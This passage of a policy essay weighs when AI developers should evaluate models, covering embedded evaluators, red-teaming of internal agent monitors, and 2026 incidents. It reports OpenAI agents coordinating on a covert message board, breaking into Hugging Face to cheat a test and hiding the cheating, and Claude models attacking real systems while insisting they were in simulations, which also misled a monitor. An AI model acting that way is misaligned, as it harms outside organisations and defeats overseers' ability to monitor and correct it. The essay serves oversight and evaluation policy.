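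Somebody still has to judge whether a checkpoint is "substantially more capable", and the developer knows the most about the checkpoint. The plan includes a penalty for a developer that wrongly claims an exemption, though annawang has not settled what it should be. The plan also doesn't count further training of a checkpoint as internal use. This exclusion makes the rule workable, but models can act on real machines during training and evaluation, so a company would need to isolate them and run a separate check for that stage.

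Restricted release also makes it unclear when a model counts as publicly deployed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post from after the announcement, argues that Anthropic probably broke its own policy by giving outside partners the model weeks before publishing its risk analysis. The policy required this analysis on public deployment but did not define “public deployment”. Anthropic evidently counted the restricted release in April as public, and the post finds no principled reason to treat the partners' earlier access differently.

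The post reaches a less certain conclusion about the 30-day rule for internal models. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview posed significant extra risks, its analysis would have been due in late March. It published on 7 April, which met the deadline only if it made that determination on or after 8 March or never made it. The post recommends requiring the determination before internal use, which seems right and is much less demanding than requiring everything to be published by then.

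It also partly answers the objection that companies will resist disclosing unreleased models. A company can pass a check without announcing the model. The fingerprint that annawang's auditor would receive identifies a checkpoint without revealing how it works. Maheshwari and colleagues would generally limit reports to the most capable or riskiest internal model, and would send details about insider threats to regulators in confidence. Anthropic's August report, which discussed two internal models, suggests that some companies will publish more than Greenblatt feared. But secrecy requires the public to trust the auditor or regulator, and neither can do much without the power to inspect the tests.

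The most serious objection is that testing before staff use is shallow, since staff use turned out to be the best check of Mythos Preview. More time and better tests would help, but some failures are so rare, or depend so much on real working conditions, that evaluators will probably keep missing them. The practical answer is to divide staff use into smaller steps. A few dozen people could begin with a version that cannot change shared systems or publish anything, while monitors read all of its work. The company could then widen access and permissions as evidence accumulates, and withdraw them if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Anthropic's small-group testing was a version of the first step, but it lasted only a day.

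## The case for continuous assessment from inside the company

Giving staff access to a model in small steps works only if somebody notices when a step goes wrong, and so far companies have mostly done this monitoring themselves. In a paper GovAI published on 21 September 2026, Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders should share this responsibility. They want independent evaluators to work permanently inside each company, with nearly the same access as its staff, and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

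Most outside evaluators still test a model over a remote connection, by sending it tasks and reading its responses. They can learn what the model can do, but not which internal systems the company lets it reach or whether anyone acts on the monitors' warnings. They can find that out by visiting the company, but what they learn goes out of date when the company gives staff a new model, adds tools or changes its monitoring.

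Suppose evaluators confirm in March that the monitors cover every coding agent, and in April a research team starts running agents through a new tool that the monitors don't cover. Evaluators who visit quarterly would find the gap in June. An evaluator based in the office might hear about the new tool the week it arrived.

Something similar happened at OpenAI, which reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. Charnock and colleagues point out that its reasoning monitors did not run on the cyber tests from which its models broke into Hugging Face. A coverage figure can be accurate and still leave out the riskiest work. Someone who can ask which activity is exempt from monitoring is more likely to notice the omission.

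Under the paper's proposal, embedded evaluators would examine, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and whether models stay aligned throughout their lifecycle. Capability tests appear only in an appendix, as a possible addition. So this view differs from the other three in what evaluators examine as well as when. A company that adopted only the minimum would still need someone to run dangerous-capability evaluations, though on-site evaluators would know when staff had gained access to a new model that needed testing.

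### Four ways to time a visit

Not every company can host evaluators permanently yet, so Charnock and colleagues also compare four ways of timing shorter reviews.

| Timing | When a review happens | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | When the company and the evaluator agree on one | Easy to arrange, and useful for trying out new methods | Nobody has to repeat it, so long gaps can follow |
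| Periodic | On fixed dates, such as every three months | Goes ahead without anyone deciding that it is needed, and lets evaluators compare results over time | The dates may not match the dangerous moments |
| Event-based | After an agreed trigger, such as a capability jump, wider permissions for agents or a failed safeguard | Directs scarce evaluators to places where the risk has changed | The company has to report the trigger, and some triggers are themselves harmful |
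| Unannounced | At a time the evaluator picks within an agreed period | Evaluators see ordinary working conditions | Hard to arrange at short notice, and companies may refuse |

A company may also agree to ad hoc reviews mainly when it expects a good result. A run of favourable reviews would then be weak evidence about the periods between them.

A company knows the date of a periodic review in advance and can prepare by choosing documents carefully or influencing what staff say. It would be much easier to brief staff before an interview than to alter three months of agent logs, so unannounced visits add most when evaluators rely on interviews and observation.

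Inspectors make unannounced visits to nuclear sites, drug factories and British restaurants, but an AI company can't easily accommodate evaluators who arrive without notice. They may first need vetting, company laptops and supervised access to systems, and staff might have to pause a large training run for them.

Stage checks rely on the developer to judge whether a new checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last. Event-based reviews share this weakness because most triggers are visible only inside the company. The company may miss a trigger or disagree with the evaluators about whether a change was big enough to count.

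On-site evaluators would reduce both problems. They would already be vetted and have laptops, so they could make a spot check at short notice, and they could see many triggers for themselves. This seems a better argument for continuous assessment than the claim that it leaves no gaps, since even a resident team can look at only a few things at a time.

### Inspectors who stay

American regulators keep inspectors permanently on site in several industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. Meat companies cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

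Charnock and colleagues expect similar practical benefits at AI companies. Resident evaluators learn the company's systems once instead of starting over at each visit. They can check whether a fix still works a month later, after the surrounding software has changed. After an incident, they can start investigating without first negotiating a contract.

The comparison is good evidence that companies with valuable secrets can operate with permanent inspectors. It is weaker evidence that AI evaluators would have the same effect, because a meat inspector works for the government and can stop production by being absent. Evaluators at an AI company are there by invitation and cannot halt a training run.

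The paper's remedy is a chain of escalation. Evaluators would first report their findings to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response. If that failed, they would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the most serious cases, they would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The authors concede that this last step may be hard to establish while the assessments remain voluntary.

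Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also come to share their outlook. Regulators deal with this by rotating inspectors and restricting where they can work next. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, whose findings would also be reviewed by fellow evaluators outside the company.

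### The first evaluators inside

The practice began in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours.

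METR (2026) described the result as a 26-page report for Anthropic, with a redacted version for some of METR's own staff, so not everyone at METR could read the full findings. The report on the four-company trial made more details public in May.

One employee each from METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read the company's code and the instructions given to its monitors, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

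That exercise also illustrates why its supporters want continuous assessment. It covered the monitoring system as of 21 July and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. When Rein and Kaufman published their account on 22 October, it described the system as it had been three months earlier.

METR and Redwood also spent six days at OpenAI investigating how agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could clarify questions and fill gaps in an early draft. On site they could ask how staff had put the data together and request a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A team already working inside OpenAI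 might have settled the terms of access in advance, but it would still have had just as many transcripts to analyze.

All three visits had an end date. Anthropic announced the first open-ended arrangement on 15 October 2026, a month after its chief executive promised evaluators ongoing access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

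Anthropic says it invites independent evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can study the private material and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto publication, while EconoTimes notes that it can require some redactions. METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion even if Anthropic removes some of the evidence for it.

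Charnock and colleagues would let a company redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, a limit Amodei has also proposed. The company would also have to publish its response, saying when it will carry out the recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. METR's first report would be due by mid-January 2027 under their quarterly standard, counting from the October announcement. Until then, most of the evidence for continuous assessment comes from time-limited visits.

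### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

The longest study inside an AI company so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, and their data included records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own description, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists data on different stages of training, the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

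METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

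That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The published data are therefore good evidence that progress has accelerated, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

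METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

The inside access was especially useful for checking Anthropic's account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure was above two.

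METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone with the private version could have known that this was too low.

The public saw much less of METR's own evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose how much they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

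This differed sharply from the spring trial at four companies, when METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. Deeper access probably explains much of the difference, since an evaluator who sees more will also see more of what the company wants to keep secret.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, although much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. The redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further, and outsiders would particularly like to check that conclusion.

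### Can METR disagree with its hosts?

In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment for the acceleration study, although Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text used to meter model use), which it used mostly to analyse the data. More generally, METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

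Operational independence is harder to achieve, because METR still needs each company's goodwill to study its internal models.

METR's published work shows some willingness to disagree with Anthropic. METR criticised the wording of the August report and doubted that Anthropic was still below one of its own warning thresholds. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the original and updated versions of the company's February report, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the update.

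These are real disagreements, but METR still accepted the August report's overall conclusion about risk. It has not yet had to tell a host with billions of dollars at stake that an important model is too dangerous to use, so its record is only modest evidence of how it would behave under that pressure. Charnock and colleagues would protect evaluators by giving them full editorial control and legal protection for work within the agreed scope. Preventing the company from ending the arrangement at will would do more for their independence, but would probably require a law.

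Six people are also a small team for the job. The acceleration study took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and addressed one main question. Six full-time evaluators have 78 person-weeks in a quarter, which is not quite enough for three studies of that size. If monitoring, agent permissions and alignment each needed one, the team would have no time left to follow up incidents or check earlier repairs.

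Few organisations can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and evaluators who move into AI companies have less time for testing before release. Rotating staff to preserve their independence makes the shortage of evaluators worse, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Hiring alone may not solve the problem. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, noted that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

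### Conclusions without evidence

Even a large and independent team might give the public little more than its opinion. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before the heavily redacted report came out.

Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, they often can't tell whether training has made it safer or just better at the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

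The comparison to nuclear power and banking needs care, because inspectors in those industries can check a company against established standards, which AI doesn't have. Cotra thinks that companies will eventually need common technical standards for managing the risk, and that nobody can write good ones without knowing what companies do now and how well it works.

Publishing the evidence would help companies learn about each other's safety methods. They do this mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster development, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators. With only a verdict to read, they would struggle to tell a good team from an incompetent or overly friendly one.

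Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For the investigation at OpenAI, METR described its methods but did not share its code or the prompts it gave to AI agents. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors can, though nobody could reasonably say the same of the acceleration report.

The gap matters because people can disagree about the same evidence. In its formal review, METR called it only "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra, in a later post that Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's report and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that the company had already reached "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't settle such questions without the most informative evidence.

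Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, however. A detailed account of how a company made its research twice as fast could help its competitors do the same, which is bad if you think AI development is already too fast. Cotra's argument is stronger for safeguards. If one company publishes a good way to monitor its agents, others can copy it and everyone is safer, provided the account doesn't also show how to get around the monitors.

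If some evidence really is too sensitive to publish, a government body could read the full report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential reading would let someone other than Anthropic and METR check whether the redacted material supports the published conclusions, though outside scientists would still lack the evidence they need.

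## Whether serious harm arises before release

The four views on timing differ partly because their supporters disagree about where the danger comes from. A thorough test just before release is early enough if nearly all the danger comes from use by customers and the public, but too late if a model can do serious damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Until 2026, the case that such damage could happen before release rested mostly on argument. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several cases in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

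### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, called Internal Model 1, later drove the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Such notes grew into a shared message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both problems late that month.

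According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. The leaders who handled the failure did not know about the message board. They had the service rebuilt, and cyber evaluations resumed.

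While taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, the agents searched online for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's network, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

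Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion on their own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI took another day to connect the two events.

METR's president, Chris Painter, described the scale of the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, and called the hack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Some agents read the board and refused to join in.

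Testing before release could not have caught this, because OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the attack, and METR had tested that model and found that it cheated unusually often. But that finding gave little indication that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

A scheduled check at the end of June would have had a better chance of catching the problem, since the logs already held a month of evidence. METR's spring assessment had closed about two months before the first note appeared. A stage check before staff use would have come too late, because the model was still in research. A stage check before the evaluations restarted might have helped, if it had required OpenAI to explain what the agents had been doing on the failed service.

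Continuous monitoring fits this incident best. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring while studying the incident, so that estimate benefits from hindsight. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June and let the work continue, so an outside evaluator on site would have made a difference only with enough influence to stop the work.

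### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In August they found a fourth, in logs that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

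All four happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, in environments built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions.

| Model | What it affected | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it tried and failed to abort its task |
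| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of a production database | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 | One company's online application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

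The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The distinction matters for when to test, because an evaluation might reveal a reckless model in advance, whereas a company fixes a bad network connection by checking the network.

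Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal it. When the company later built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so two or three trials of the right scenario would probably have exposed the behaviour. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, in its weeks of internal use, was too rare for a short review to find. This behaviour was missed because nobody had thought to test a cyber exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Testing more often would have helped only if somebody had also thought of new scenarios.

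Assessment on a fixed schedule also missed the January incident. METR's spring assessment and its first visit to Anthropic both came soon afterwards, but Anthropic did not find the incident until August. METR's visitor was studying a different part of the company's monitoring. Even continuous assessment can miss a problem in a partner's test environment if evaluators are examining something else.

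Checking the environment's internet connections before the first run would have had a good chance of catching the problem, and could be part of a stage check. So would live review of the logs, which Anthropic listed among the precautions it could have taken. In replays, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

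### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot on the live internet, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI rated the event less severe than its earlier incidents.

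OpenAI stopped the run and then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It decided to begin a new run with more alignment training rather than restart the affected one.

Neither a release test nor a quarterly check could have prompted a response this quickly. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, as supporters of stage checks recommend. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the second assumption held. A review before training is therefore more useful if it requires a second line of defence instead of only checking whether the first one works.

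OpenAI's alignment monitoring covered the September run but not the July one, which probably explains much of the difference between nine days and 15 minutes. The September incident was also far simpler, so it provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice hundreds of agents that were trying to hide.

### More testing can mean more exposure

Most of these break-ins happened while companies were testing for dangerous capabilities. To learn the most a model can do, evaluators remove its safeguards and ask it to attack a target. If the isolation around the test fails, the test itself creates the danger it was meant to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

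A simple estimate shows how this risk grows with the amount of testing:

expected harmful runs = *n* × *c* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of test runs, *c* is the chance that isolation fails in a run, and *h* is the chance that a model then does harm. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a quarter would expect about 0.4 harmful runs a quarter. If it repeated all 10,000 every month, it would expect about 1.3.

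These figures are only illustrative, since four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company through the same faulty set-up. But the formula also implies that a company can test three times as often at no extra risk if it makes isolation a third as likely to fail in each test.

The estimate treats each run as separate, but OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery let others out as well. Running thousands of agents at once can therefore be more dangerous than running the same number one after another, unless the company isolates them from one another. The choice of tasks also affects the risk. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved any of a set of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Letting an agent give up on an impossible task might remove much of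 its reason to break out.

Keeping safeguards on during more of the tests would also help. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Tests of maximum cyber skill need the safeguards off, but many checks of a model's tendencies do not. A company could run those checks often with safeguards on, and reserve its most isolated machines for the cyber tests without them.

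Outside evaluators face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the evaluators had deliberately let it access. Realistic tests often need such access, and a company that hosts more evaluators has more test environments to secure.

None of this is a good argument for testing only at release. The first unauthorised message in May and the September escape both happened in training, when no capability test was under way. A developer that cut back its tests would still have agents running on its machines, and would know less about what they could do. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot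 show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

### Attacks with models people can already use

Harm after release has a longer history. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes a December 2025 congressional hearing about a Chinese state-backed group that had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets with little human direction.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI saves time for people attacking industrial control systems and lets less skilled people take part. He said it is not necessarily producing new ways to attack those systems.

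Gaudette described a case in which an AI system helped an attacker find the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. Liu reports that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

These attacks are a reason to put safeguards on released models, but they are weaker evidence for concentrating on one test of each new frontier model. An attacker can also use another developer's model, and OpenAI expects many of these models, including open ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon. A thorough assessment of the next Claude or GPT would not reduce the risk from those models. Testing before release matters most for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterward.

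### Damage so far and the worst case

The known damage does not clearly favour either side. On a rough count, the disclosed incidents during training and testing affected a few dozen outside organisations, accounts and systems, and the Chinese group's campaign had about 30 targets. Misuse may still have done more harm in total, because that campaign was only one case and spies can use what they steal, whereas OpenAI's agents were only looking for the answers to a test.

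The largest incident inside a company was more sophisticated than a typical attack from outside. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws at a scale that few criminal groups could match. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called the breach serious and costly, though less severe than a plane crash. Neither incidents inside companies nor attacks from outside are known to have caused harm near the scale that Shevlane and colleagues call extreme.

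The worst harms before and after release are harder to compare. After release, the worst is probably a malicious user getting enough help from the model to build a biological weapon. The company can test for the ability to give such help just before release, and can still withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards.

The most serious possibility before release is that a company could lose control of agents with access to its computing power and its next models. No decision about release would prevent this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the same Senate hearing that companies with automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he puts the chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

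The incidents so far are limited evidence for that scenario. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's models never left their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done. In the spring, METR judged that agents could start small rogue deployments but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's network without any long-term goal, and a larger group with the same narrow aim could do much more damage.

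Monitoring may also become less effective. Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn told senators that at least one OpenAI model had been reasoning a year earlier in ways people could not fully understand. The quick response in September and OpenAI's estimate for July both depend on monitors that can detect what a model is doing, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to do that. If that method stops working, the danger before release could grow even without more agents.

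The known damage does not show whether the danger is greater before or after release, so the case for earlier checks depends mostly on how bad a failure inside a company could become. The incidents do show that the danger begins before employees use a model. A rule that took effect when employees first got access would have missed all of these incidents unless it also covered training and testing.

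### Events that nobody has reported

All these comparisons rely on what companies have found and chosen to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. A developer may have no known incidents only because it has not searched its logs. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

Companies can also keep quiet about what they know. OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and used it as another message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks before it became public in September. The experts quoted by Common Dreams say that everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident apparently did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over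 documents and testify.

The record of public misuse has gaps as well. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

Theft of an unreleased model would be especially hard to detect. A thief who copied the weights would leave the original in place and have reason to stay silent, so the company might never notice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that in September security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. The public knows about that intrusion, but a foreign intelligence service that did the same would not announce it. The intrusion also shows how the two kinds of harm can combine, since one company's model can help someone steal another company's unreleased work.

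Dangerous-capability tests can show how much a thief would gain from stealing a model's weights, but finding out whether a theft has happened requires security logs and people who can inspect them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually examine how well the weights are protected too, which would give outsiders at least some idea of how difficult a theft would be.

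## How much a model can change between two checks

A company that checks its models every few months relies on each result until the next check, while its models keep improving. OpenAI's agents began causing problems during training, so a company can't assume that a new model is harmless before testing it. It needs to know how long it can rely on an old result.

### The longest safe interval

Suppose a company measures its best model on some scale of ability and has marked a threshold on that scale, above which its present safeguards would be too weak. Four quantities determine how long it can wait before testing again:

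- The margin, *m*, is the distance from the measured ability to the threshold.
- The measurement error, *e*, is how far the model's true ability may lie above the measured one.
- The growth rate, *g*, is how much the best model's ability rises each month.
- The response time, *r*, is how many months the company needs to run the next check, interpret it and strengthen its safeguards.

Tests give only a lower bound on ability, so the company can count on a distance of *m* − *e* at most. Its models will cover that distance in (*m* − *e*) ÷ *g* months. If the next check starts after *T* months, the new safeguards will be ready after *T* + *r* months, and they have to be ready before a model reaches the threshold. The interval must therefore satisfy:

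*T* < (*m* − *e*) ÷ *g* − *r*

A company can measure progress in doublings, for instance of the length of task that a model can complete. Suppose the margin is three doublings, the error is one doubling and the response takes two months. That leaves two doublings the company can count on. If ability doubles every four months, they will last eight months, and the company must check within six. If ability doubles every two months, they will last four months, and it must check within two. Doubling the pace cuts the interval to a third because the response still takes two months.

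With the same margin of three doublings, other values give these longest intervals:

| Ability doubles every | Error of 1 doubling, response in 2 months | Error of 2 doublings, response in 2 months | Error of 1 doubling, response in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 months | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | None | 3 months |
| 1 month | None | None | 1 month |

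"None" means that no schedule is fast enough, so the company would have to strengthen its safeguards now or stop training stronger models. While growth is slow, better measurement lengthens the interval between checks far more than a faster response does. At one doubling every four months, removing one doubling of error adds four months, while responding a month sooner adds one.

The safe interval also shrinks as models approach the threshold. In the first example, six months of growth leaves the company with one and a half of its three doublings at the next check. It can count on only half a doubling of that, or two months. Its response time is also two months, so it must start strengthening its safeguards immediately. A company can keep to a fixed six-month schedule only if it keeps renewing the margin, which is the purpose of a safety buffer.

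### How fast ability is growing

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since then, but that estimate is based on a different index. If the same speedup applied to time horizons, they would now double every two to three months. With the margin, error and response time from the first example, the company would then have to check every two and a half to four months, so quarterly checks might be just frequent enough, but six-monthly checks would not be.

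Forecasts of this pace have been wrong by a lot, even over short periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, which is about one doubling every two months. By early March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

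In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

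There is no single growth rate to put into the formula. Coding and mathematics are easy to train because a program can check the answers automatically, which it can't do for the choice of a promising research direction. A company worried about cyberattacks should probably assume the faster rate of the checkable skills, because a program can also check whether a break-in worked. For fully automated AI research, the coding trend may overstate how close a model is to that capability, unless progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgement.

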